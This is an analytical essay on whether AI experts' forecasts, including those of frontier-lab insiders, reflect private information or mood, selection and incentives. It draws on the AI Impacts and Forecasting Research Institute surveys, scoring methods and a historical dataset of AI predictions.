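# Expert Surveys on AI Progress: Private Information or Sentiment

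## What AI expert surveys ask, and who answers

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence ask people who know the field for dates, probabilities or quantities about its future. A typical question asks for the year by which machines will have an even chance of doing some task as well as people, or for the share of working hours in which people will use AI by 2030. Researchers have run such surveys repeatedly since 2016. The surveys differ in whom they ask, how many people reply, how they word the questions, and whether anybody later checks the answers. Some respondents work at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These insiders can see unreleased models, results and plans that other respondents cannot.

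Suppose a researcher at one of these companies says that an AI system that can do a research engineer's whole job is two years away. A listener can't tell from that statement alone why the researcher made it. The laboratory may hold an unpublished result that points that way. But the researcher may also just have had a good month, own shares in the company, or have joined it because they already expected fast progress. The researcher and the listener may also mean different things by "whole job".

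Four terms distinguish these possibilities, and a builder's promise to finish a kitchen by June can illustrate them. Private information means facts relevant to the outcome that the respondent knows and the public does not, as when the builder has seen the delivery note for the cabinets. Sentiment is the part of an expectation that comes from mood rather than evidence about the outcome, as when the builder says June because the sun is out and the last job went well. Incentive bias is a shift in the answer because the respondent gains from being believed or from fitting in. A builder who wants the contract, for example, has a reason to name an early month. Selection is distortion that arises because the people who answer differ from those who do not. If a homeowner calls ten builders and only two call back, those two probably have gaps in their schedules, and their dates will be earlier than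 those of builders in general.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It writes to people who have recently published at the main machine-learning conferences and asks them about the pace and consequences of AI. The 2016 round led to the paper *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts repeated almost all of the questions in the summer of 2022 (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022) and again in October 2023 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of that third round. AI Impacts sent out the fourth in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026.

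| Round | Researchers invited | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 |

The last column concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the surveys define as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate set of respondents answers a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which every occupation can be fully automated. The answers are decades apart, although the two milestones sound nearly equivalent. In the 2024 round, the year for even odds of FAOL was 2098, 56 years after the year for HLMI.

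AI Impacts asked the date questions in two formats. Some respondents get fixed probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and fill in the year by which each is reached. Others get fixed years and fill in probabilities. Grace and her co-authors fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average crossed 50 percent. A headline date such as 2047 is therefore calculated, and few respondents, if any, may have given it as an answer. The date can move because a minority now expect the milestone much sooner, even if everyone else's answers stay the same.

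AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, which uses the 2023 round as its example, explains that most questions go to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents, so that the survey can cover more ground without tiring anyone. On average, 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it, and 95 percent of those who began the survey reached the last page. Critics have sometimes mistaken the small number of answers to a question for a sign that respondents skipped it.

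Getting people to begin is harder. AI Impacts kept the invitation vague (the topic was "the future of AI progress"), sent reminders, and paid respondents about $50 each, regardless of how accurate or careful their answers were. A 15 percent response rate is ordinary for a mailing of this size. The *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10 percent. AI Impacts also looked up details of nonrespondents. Women took part at about 66 percent of the base rate. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84 percent of it, and because those who answered expected HLMI earlier than others did, their underrepresentation probably made the combined date slightly later. These checks can detect differences between demographic groups, but not differences in temperament between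 researchers of the same sex, country and employer.

For the 2024 round the details come from the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach who had published in 2023 at six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. It received 2,052 replies to its 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 of them after it had removed people whom it had invited by mistake. By the time the results appeared the answers were more than 18 months old, so they say nothing about how researchers reacted to the models of 2025 and 2026. (AI Impacts' own page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, bills the round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the year before.)

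According to the survey paper, staff of the frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. Most respondents in this series have therefore never seen an unreleased frontier model. They have read the papers, tried the methods, and have a feel for which results hold up. That knowledge is useful, but most of it is skill at reading public evidence. Private information from the laboratories would therefore explain little of any success the AI Impacts forecasts have, and inaccurate forecasts would not show that insiders know nothing.

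The AI Impacts *FAQ* acknowledges that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and asks readers to treat them as rough estimates. It argues that policy has to rest on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. Grace and colleagues also point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, which is a different skill from forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, credits such surveys with reaching people who have direct knowledge of technical progress, but notes that no expert can have a track record of predicting the arrival of human-level AI, because it has no precedent.

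### A tournament and a standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people predict, has designed two projects that put more emphasis on accuracy. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants: 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The experts came from several fields, including AI, nuclear war and biological risk, so well under 80 of them could speak about AI with authority. Over several months, participants forecast first alone and then in teams, and wrote out their reasons to try to persuade one another.

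Rewarding accuracy is simple when a question resolves within a year or two, but much harder when the question is about 2100, since no participant will wait that long for a prize. The XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what other participants would answer and scored well if they came close. This gives people a reason to think hard about a question whose answer isn't yet known. But it rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, which is a weakness for anyone hoping to learn what insiders know. Someone who had seen a secret result, and knew that the others had not, would gain nothing from it on that part of the score.

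The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing group that has received new questions every month since 2025. It began with roughly 340 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies. The Institute also put the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. In both LEAP and the XPT, people agree in advance to answer many questions, so neither has a response rate comparable to AI Impacts' 10 percent. Selection happens earlier, when the Institute decides whom to approach and those people decide whether to commit the time.

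LEAP's questions tend to be narrower than when machines will do everything. One question is what share of American working hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The experts' answer was 18 percent and the public's median was 10 percent, according to Portfolio. Many of the questions resolve within a few years, so the Institute can compare forecasts with outcomes. Insider.gr, in a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes this measurement over time as part of the programme's purpose. LEAP panellists therefore know that their answers will be checked, which AI Impacts respondents asked about 2047 have no reason to expect.

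Some LEAP questions still ask panellists to predict other people's judgments, and the Institute once misdescribed the answers to one of them. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. A reader objected that panellists had instead estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the state of AI. The Institute accepted the point and reworded its report. An expert who is almost certain that progress will be middling, but expects colleagues to disagree about how to describe it, could honestly answer 23 percent while thinking the rapid scenario much less likely than that.

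### Asking inside the laboratories

No survey of comparable size and openness covers staff at the AI laboratories, who have the best view of progress. Laboratories do poll their own staff, but mostly about how much faster AI makes their work. Evidence of what staff think about the future of the field comes mainly from interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and others from universities. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about timelines, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the laboratory researchers were. This may be because laboratory staff have seen something the academics have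 not, or because people who believe in explosive growth go to work at laboratories, and 25 interviews cannot show which explanation is right.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded 22 video interviews and has published twelve, with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report on the series, relays Palisade's statement that it approached people through its contacts, that those with something to say were most likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Such interviews offer no reward for accuracy, and most statements in them are too vague to score.

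### Scoring a forecast

Researchers mostly judge forecasts that are precise enough to score by their calibration and Brier score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. The Brier score measures the size of the errors. For a yes-or-no question, it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A lower average over many questions is better, and saying 50 percent every time gives an average of 0.25.

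A forecaster can be well calibrated without any special knowledge. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning without looking outside will be perfectly calibrated over the year. A neighbour who checks a radar image will also be calibrated, but will have a much better Brier score because their forecasts go up before wet days and down before dry ones.

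### Why being right does not settle it

People who study these surveys interpret the answers in three ways, all of which can apply to the same respondent to different degrees. On the information view, experts, and especially insiders, report what they know, so their answers reflect evidence that isn't yet public. On the sentiment view, the answers mostly reflect mood, selection and incentives, and would be much the same whatever the unpublished results were. On the wording view, many respondents have no settled forecast and form one largely in response to how the question is worded.

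A single correct forecast cannot show how informative a researcher's forecasts are, because it does not show what the researcher would have said if the milestone were further away. Suppose a listener thinks a milestone has a 30 percent chance of arriving within two years, and then hears a researcher say "two years". If such researchers say this 90 percent of the time when the milestone is that close and 80 percent of the time when it is not, the listener should move from 30 percent to about 33 percent. If they say it 90 percent of the time when the milestone is that close but only 20 percent of the time when it is not, the listener should move to about 66 percent. In both cases, the researcher is equally likely to say "two years" before a milestone that does arrive by then, and can claim the same success afterwards.

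Fast progress makes the problem worse because it favours the forecasts of anyone disposed to expect speed. As long as progress keeps surprising people, an enthusiast who has read nothing will forecast better than a careful sceptic, and so will someone who extrapolates from a published chart. Having many respondents doesn't help much. HLMI can arrive only once, so if 1,580 people who read the same papers all predict the year correctly, that is closer to one success than to 1,580. A forecast based on private information can also fail. An insider may know for certain that a new model works, predict that customers will have it by spring, and be wrong because the company decides to hold it back.

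## The view that insiders report what they know

People who hold the information view point out that most frontier AI research happens inside a few companies. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gives this as the reason outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress. If he is right, an employee who expects fast progress may simply be describing what they have already seen at work.

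In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, the forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that AI companies have internal models stronger than any they sell. He adds that they can run these models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as an ordinary customer. Staff therefore see both better models and more of what any given model can do.

Mowshowitz's own argument is about how people react to evidence. On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a report based on Anthropic's internal data, and many readers came away expecting faster progress. He found their surprise odd because people with access to such data "were already shouting from the rooftops", so outsiders could have guessed how the data would affect them. This argument is better than an appeal to insiders' authority because it leads to a prediction that outsiders who see the same evidence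 will move towards the insiders' view. It is still incomplete, because employees who found the data unremarkable had no reason to speak out.

### What an insider can see

The material that Anthropic shared with METR shows some of the information a laboratory keeps private. According to Mowshowitz, it included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, a history of efficiency gains, and forecasts of how a future model would score. Many employees see some of this material, though few see all of it.

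Unreleased models are the most obvious kind of private information, and results from small training runs are another. Before a company pays for a large model, it can train several small ones, plot how their results improve with size, and extend the line. Staff who have seen that plot can forecast the large model's results before the model exists. Staff who have seen the company's compute plans know how many chips it expects to have next year, and so how large a model it could train. They also know which approaches have failed. An outsider may read that a method is promising without knowing that two companies have tried it and given up.

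Insiders' private information also includes their company's intentions, which differ from the rest because they partly cause the outcome. An employee who knows that a launch is planned for March relies more on the company's schedule than on a forecast.

| What the insider knows | What it helps to forecast | How long the advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Results of unreleased models | New test records and launches | Weeks to about four months in the 2026 cases below |
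| Results of small training runs | The strength of the next large model | Until the company announces that model, perhaps a year |
| Compute plans | The size of models over one to three years | Until suppliers, investors or building sites reveal them |
| Failed approaches | Which promising methods will disappoint | Possibly years, until a rival publishes the failure or makes the method work |
| The company's intentions | Launch dates and research priorities | Until the company announces its plan or changes it |

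Only the durations in the first row come from dated cases. The others are rough judgements about how laboratories operate.

### How far ahead the laboratories are

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra shows how to measure the gap and how easy it is to measure the wrong one. On 1 August 2026 the company announced that an internal version of the model had solved ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* (2026). On 8 September Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) described Astra as newly released. The public therefore waited about five weeks to use a model whose mathematical ability OpenAI had already announced.

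Those five weeks are the gap between announcement and release. Forecasters could know about the ability from 1 August, when it was announced. It was private before then, while the model was finding the proofs. During that private period, people also used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, as an OpenAI statement in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* explains. The announcement date alone does not show how long this work took.

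The start date of OpenAI's next mathematical result is clearer. In September the company said that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* reports that OpenAI began work on 1 September and that the model took 88 hours, with as many as 10,000 AI agents taking part. OpenAI announced the result on a Tuesday that month, so it can have kept the solution to itself for at most about three and a half weeks. The model itself was still unreleased in October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of its results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

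The longest interval is Anthropic's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal models from METR's report, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, and Anthropic had still not released it when the report came out on 5 November, 14 to 18 weeks later.

Anthropic had already published an estimate that its models were improving at 1.7 times their earlier rate. METR's estimate was 1.9 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it was higher because METR had included newer, unreleased models. Both estimates fall within the 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On this measure, including the unreleased models made the acceleration look somewhat larger, but outsiders could already learn about most of it from Anthropic's own documents.

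### Three conditions

Private information can improve a survey answer only if the respondent knows something unpublished that bears on the question. Respondents must also see the connection and be willing to let the answer reflect what they know.

Researchers could ask experts whether a particular company will, within six months, release a model that beats the best public score on a named mathematics test, and whether HLMI will exist within twenty years.

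An employee on the right team probably meets the first condition for the six-month question. If companies hold finished models for one to four months before release, the model that decides the answer may already be running, or at least be in training. The same unpublished facts mean the employee also meets the condition for the twenty-year question, but they may still know very little about 2046.

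The two questions differ on the second condition. An internal test score bears almost directly on what happens over the next six months. Over twenty years, it covers only the earliest progress, and most of the rest depends on methods nobody has invented, chips nobody has designed, and decisions governments and companies have not yet made.

A simple model shows how quickly the advantage can shrink. It divides the future into half-years and assumes that progress in each is equally uncertain and independent of progress in the others. An outsider's forecast of total progress over *n* half-years then has a variance (the average squared error) of *n* units. The model generously assumes that the insider knows exactly how much progress the first half-year will bring, but no more than the outsider about the rest. The insider's variance is therefore *n* − 1 units. The typical error is the square root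 of the variance, so the insider's error divided by the outsider's is √((*n* − 1)/*n*).

At six months the insider makes no error. At one year the insider's typical error is 29 percent smaller than the outsider's, at five years about 5 percent smaller, and at twenty years about 1.3 percent smaller. A survey of a few hundred people could not reliably detect the twenty-year difference.

A defender of the information view can reject the assumption that the half-years are independent. If progress has a steady underlying speed that insiders know better than outsiders do, this knowledge would help with twenty-year forecasts as well as one-year forecasts, because an error about speed grows with every year of the forecast. Insiders would have this kind of knowledge if they had learned that AI was speeding up their laboratory's research, or that a whole line of work was a dead end.

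This reply is fair, and it means that the formula probably overstates how fast the advantage fades over the first few years, but I would not extend the reply to twenty years. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. McCandlish, who works at Anthropic, told readers that AI was speeding up the research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". Insiders who are this unsure of the present speed can't know much about the speed in 2040. What they do learn also tends to reach the public within months, through announcements and new products.

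The third condition is harder to meet for short-range questions. An employee who knows a launch date may have signed an agreement not to reveal it, and answering a question about the next six months would come close to doing so. The same person can talk freely about HLMI because they know little about it that is secret. An answer may also omit private information out of habit. Someone who has believed for years that HLMI will arrive around 2040 may repeat that date without considering whether last week's training run should change it.

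So the view is strongest for questions about one company's next model, and much weaker for questions about when HLMI will arrive, which AI surveys are best known for.

### What staff can't see, and can't say

Even on short-range questions, people who work at a laboratory don't always know what its models can do. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Alexander Wei, who led the work, told Scientific American that a few months before the contest his team had seen its results improve and felt that it "had a shot". Prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold by the end of that year at under 20 percent, on slightly stricter criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. So the team had useful private information. But The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough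 in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that, according to Noam Brown, one of the researchers, the result surprised people inside OpenAI too, which suggests that much of the staff knew little more than the public did.

Surveys usually report a median or mean, which can hide the answers of the few respondents who have inside knowledge. Suppose 100 employees answer a question. The five on the relevant team say 80 percent, and the other 95 say 20 percent. The median is 20 percent and the mean is 23 percent.

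Staff also see inside only one company. If the question is whether any laboratory will reach a milestone, an employee whose laboratory has already reached it can confidently answer yes. But an employee whose laboratory has tried and failed can't be nearly as confident in answering no, because a rival may have succeeded. Such private information will therefore produce more confident forecasts of success than of failure, even if everybody answers honestly.

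Confidentiality is the next difficulty, as METR's report illustrates. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster". If a company won't let an invited reviewer publish such details, its employees can hardly disclose them in a survey's comment box.

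Insiders who can't disclose what they know may still be able to reflect it in a number. An anonymous respondent who moves an estimate from 40 to 85 percent reveals no method, score or date. An interview can't do this, which is probably the best reason to ask insiders for probabilities in a survey. But nobody else can check the reason for the change.

The remaining objection is that what insiders know is often already public. During 2026 OpenAI repeatedly published results from models it had not released. In February it ran an internal model on ten research-level problems and shared the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). In May OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later confirmed that the model was unreleased. The ten Astra results,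 the Navier–Stokes result and the 722 manuscripts followed between August and October. Companies have good commercial reasons to publicize their successes early.

Unpublished results also spread by rumour. OpenAI told CNN that it started working on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing that somebody had solved another of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on Navier–Stokes with an Anthropic researcher and had contacted OpenAI about their results. OpenAI says that it did not see their work before they released it. The exact route is unclear, but news of unpublished work was travelling between companies and a university before the public heard anything. A well-connected professor may know more about some questions than most laboratory employees, so grouping survey respondents by employer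 is a poor way to group them by what they know.

Even after a lab announces a result, insiders have a better idea than outsiders of how far to trust it. METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that OpenAI's October release left out the prompts and the compute time for individual problems. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating claims that a single agent had solved problems at the first attempt as unverified until others could use the model.

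### Analysts with secret files

People who doubt the value of inside knowledge often cite a comparison from American intelligence. In November 2013, David Ignatius wrote in his Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* that top forecasters from universities and elsewhere had performed "about 30 percent better" than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. The forecasters belonged to the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock and funded by an intelligence research agency. If amateurs using public information can outperform these analysts, secret information would seem to be worth very little.

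The claim spread widely. Karvetski (2021) repeats a figure of over 30 percent in *Superforecasters*, a white paper from the company Good Judgment. But versions of the claim differ in which groups they compare. Ignatius compared top forecasters with average analysts. Tetlock compared the Good Judgment Project as a whole with a prediction market for analysts who had classified information, and gave the project's margin as 25 or 30 percent. AI Impacts quotes him in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

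That market ran on the intelligence agencies' classified network from 2010 to 2020. Participants traded contracts on world events using points rather than money, and a contract's price served as the group's estimate of the event's probability. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

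*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by the research consultancy Arb, traces the claim to an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein and others. On 139 geopolitical questions, the Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15 on a form of the Brier score and the classified market scored 0.23, a gap of 34.7 percent before rounding. The winning method combined recent forecasts from a much larger pool than the superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. Good Judgment later confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters.

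The gap does not isolate the effect of access to secrets, because the two groups' forecasts were also combined differently. The outsiders did better when their forecasts were combined with a sophisticated formula and compared with the analysts' thinly traded prediction market. When Arb compared the project's own prediction market with the classified one, the two did about equally well. A simple average of the outsiders' forecasts did notably worse than the intelligence community.

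The researchers had also picked the winning formula after seeing the results, although several other formulas came within 2 percent of it. Christian Ruhl, who commented on the post, pointed out that analysts are specialists and that nobody outside knows which questions they chose to answer. An expert on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing the price of the rouble for fun, in which case the market did not measure how well experts can forecast using secrets in their own field.

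Other comparisons are also hard to interpret. Samotin and colleagues report that the classified market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, but Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, argued that the evidence did not yet support that. He was criticising Stastny and Lehner (2018), *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. In that study, five analysts gave their own forecasts, read intelligence reports, and then estimated the probabilities that the reports implied. Because the reports mostly used words such as "likely", the result depended partly on how the analysts interpreted them. Still, reading the reports did not make the analysts more accurate on average, which counts somewhat against the information view.

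I think the comparison shows that access to secrets gave the analysts no visible advantage over a similar market of outsiders. It doesn't show that outsiders were 30 percent better, or that secrets were useless on the questions they concerned. Laboratory staff are also in a different position from intelligence analysts, who study another government through fragments of information. An OpenAI employee asked about OpenAI's next launch is closer to a clerk in that government's foreign ministry. The comparison is more relevant when the employee has to use partial information to answer a broad question, such as when HLMI will arrive.

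Secrecy also affects how people judge the information they receive. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign-policy decisions. In the first, people gave more weight to secret information than to public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, people judged government documents to be of higher quality when they were secret. The researchers wrote in The New York Times that people rated otherwise identical information as more accurate and reliable when it was labeled secret.

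A listener who hears that a researcher "has seen things" is likely to give the information too much weight because it is secret, and may change a forecast more than the same facts would justify if they were public. The researcher can also overrate an internal chart simply because few people have seen it. An honest insider's forecast could therefore rest on private information and still be overconfident.

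## The view that answers reflect mood, selection and incentives

People who hold the sentiment view accept that a laboratory employee who says "ten years" usually means it. They claim that the employee would have said the same even if the company's unpublished results had been half as good.

The lack of feedback makes this view plausible. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether a forecast was right, but a researcher who predicts HLMI for 2045 gets no such feedback for years, so nothing corrects a habit of answering too early or too late. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, base this argument on psychological research into expertise. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn how they did, but they can't practice this way when predicting the arrival of the first human-level AI.

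### Five mechanisms

Mood is the simplest of the three explanations. After an impressive model comes out and people use it for a week, they give earlier dates for HLMI. Some of that shift is reasonable, because a release is evidence. The mood explanation accounts for the rest, and it predicts that answers will jump even on questions the release hardly bears on, and that part of the jump will fade.

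80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts, says ChatGPT caused many people to shorten their estimates, and the median date for HLMI in the AI Impacts survey moved more than a decade earlier between the rounds before and after ChatGPT's release. But the evidence also gave people reason to revise their estimates, whatever their mood. AI Impacts also recruits respondents anew for each round, so a change in its median can reflect a change in who replied. Surveying the same panel repeatedly avoids most of that problem. The LEAP panel has now answered a summer 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040 for a second time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

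Selection can shift a survey's result without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that half of 1,000 computing graduates expect human-level AI in 20 years and the other half expect it in 60. AI companies hire 30 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, or 150 and 50 people. If 20 percent of the 150 and 10 percent of the 50 reply to a survey, the researchers receive 35 answers. Of these, 30 (86 percent) predict 20 years, although the graduates were evenly split and nobody has learned anything about AI. If selection produces the gap between employees and outsiders, that gap should already exist on an employee's first day.

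The financial incentive to sound optimistic is clearest in public statements. Many laboratory staff own shares, whose value depends partly on what investors expect of AI, and high expectations also help a company that is raising funds or preparing to go public. Investors can sue over a false fact, but a hopeful date for HLMI is an opinion and much harder to challenge. However, one anonymous answer among 1,580 doesn't move a share price, so calculated exaggeration is a poor explanation for the AI Impacts results, and wishful thinking is a better one. Someone who has turned down a safer job in exchange for shares would like fast progress to be true. If that hope affects answers, shareholders should give earlier dates than people who do similar work without shares. That comparison is hard to make fairly, because people who accept pay in shares probably already expected the company to do well.

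Conformity pushes colleagues towards the company's view. They eat lunch together and use the same vocabulary, and doubting the company's main assumption may hurt their careers. This makes their combined answers less informative. If the errors of any two colleagues have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* answers is about as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 colleagues and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three independent answers, and adding another thousand colleagues would barely raise the number.

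Agreement inside a laboratory is weak evidence of conformity, because new employees will move towards the prevailing view over their first months whether they are conforming or reading the company's internal results for the first time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also offers some testimony against strong conformity. It describes people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, who often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

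Policy motives can favour early or late dates. Someone who fears AI and wants governments to act has a reason to name an early date, because governments rarely hurry over something fifty years away. A company that wants public money for data centres can use the same date to argue for it. Alarm can also work as advertising, since a product that needs special laws sounds powerful. People who want governments to stay out have a reason to name a late date.

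A survey from 2012 and 2013 gives a rough check on whether experts who expect advanced AI sooner are also more alarmed about it. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups, including people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broad, human-level ability) and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. The AGI group expected human-level machines sooner, and on average put the chance that their long-run effect would be an existential catastrophe at 24 percent, against 8 percent among the top authors. The AGI group also gave a higher chance of an extremely good outcome (28 percent against 20), which counts against a policy motive, because people exaggerating danger to win regulation would have little reason to exaggerate the benefits too. The AGI group seems to have expected bigger effects of every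 kind.

| Mechanism | Direction of the shift | Pattern it predicts | What anonymity does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Follows recent news | Most people move together after a release, then partly move back | Nothing |
| Selection | Usually towards earlier dates | Gaps between groups that exist before people join | Nothing |
| Money | Usually towards earlier dates | Larger shifts in public and among shareholders | Removes most of the gain from exaggerating, but leaves wishful thinking |
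| Conformity | Towards the house view | Newcomers drift, and colleagues agree more than their evidence justifies | Removes the fear of disagreeing openly, but leaves habits of thought |
| Policy motive | Either way | Larger shifts on questions that officials read | Leaves a group free to push the published median |

### Predictions since 1950

The best-known evidence for the sentiment view is a collection of old predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year. He used the year to which the predictor gave a 50 percent probability, or the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

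Armstrong and Sotala used the dates to test two popular theories about why AI predictions go wrong. According to the first, the Maes–Garreau law, people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their lives, in time to save them from death. The data did not support it. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die, only 12 gave a date within five years of the estimated death date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of an edited version of the same collection, found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a predictor's age and how long they expected to wait for AI.

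The second theory, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, fit the predictions better. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39 percent) of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed, most of them made before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s, and their dates had much the same spread. Armstrong and Sotala repeat a common explanation based on incentives. A date about twenty years away makes a researcher's present work look important but is too far off for anyone to prove the researcher wrong during the current stage of a career.

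Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had added nothing, because experts and non-experts had produced nearly identical patterns. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that this conclusion rested on a mistake, because the published spreadsheet doesn't record whether each predictor was an expert. It records how the predictor reached the date, and one possible entry is "expert authority", which seems to mean that the date came from an expert's unexplained judgement. Exactly 62 predictions carry that label. An AI researcher who gave reasons or built a model was therefore counted as a non-expert, and Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec each appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

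Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by who had made them. He warned that the data was "incredibly sparse".

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The corrected table supports the incentive explanation better than the original comparison did. If people predict dates about twenty years ahead because such dates help their careers, the cluster should be largest among those whose careers depend on AGI, and it is. In the mistaken version, people with nothing at stake clustered just as much, which incentives would not explain. But selection explains the corrected table equally well, because people who expect human-level AI in twenty years have more reason to work on it than people who expect it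 in 150 years.

The original collection also included duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person, and survey results counted as one prediction each. AI Impacts cut it from 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing these entries. Armstrong's midpoint rule could also assign dates half a century apart to people who probably meant the same thing, such as one who said "in about 100 years" and another who said "within about 100 years".

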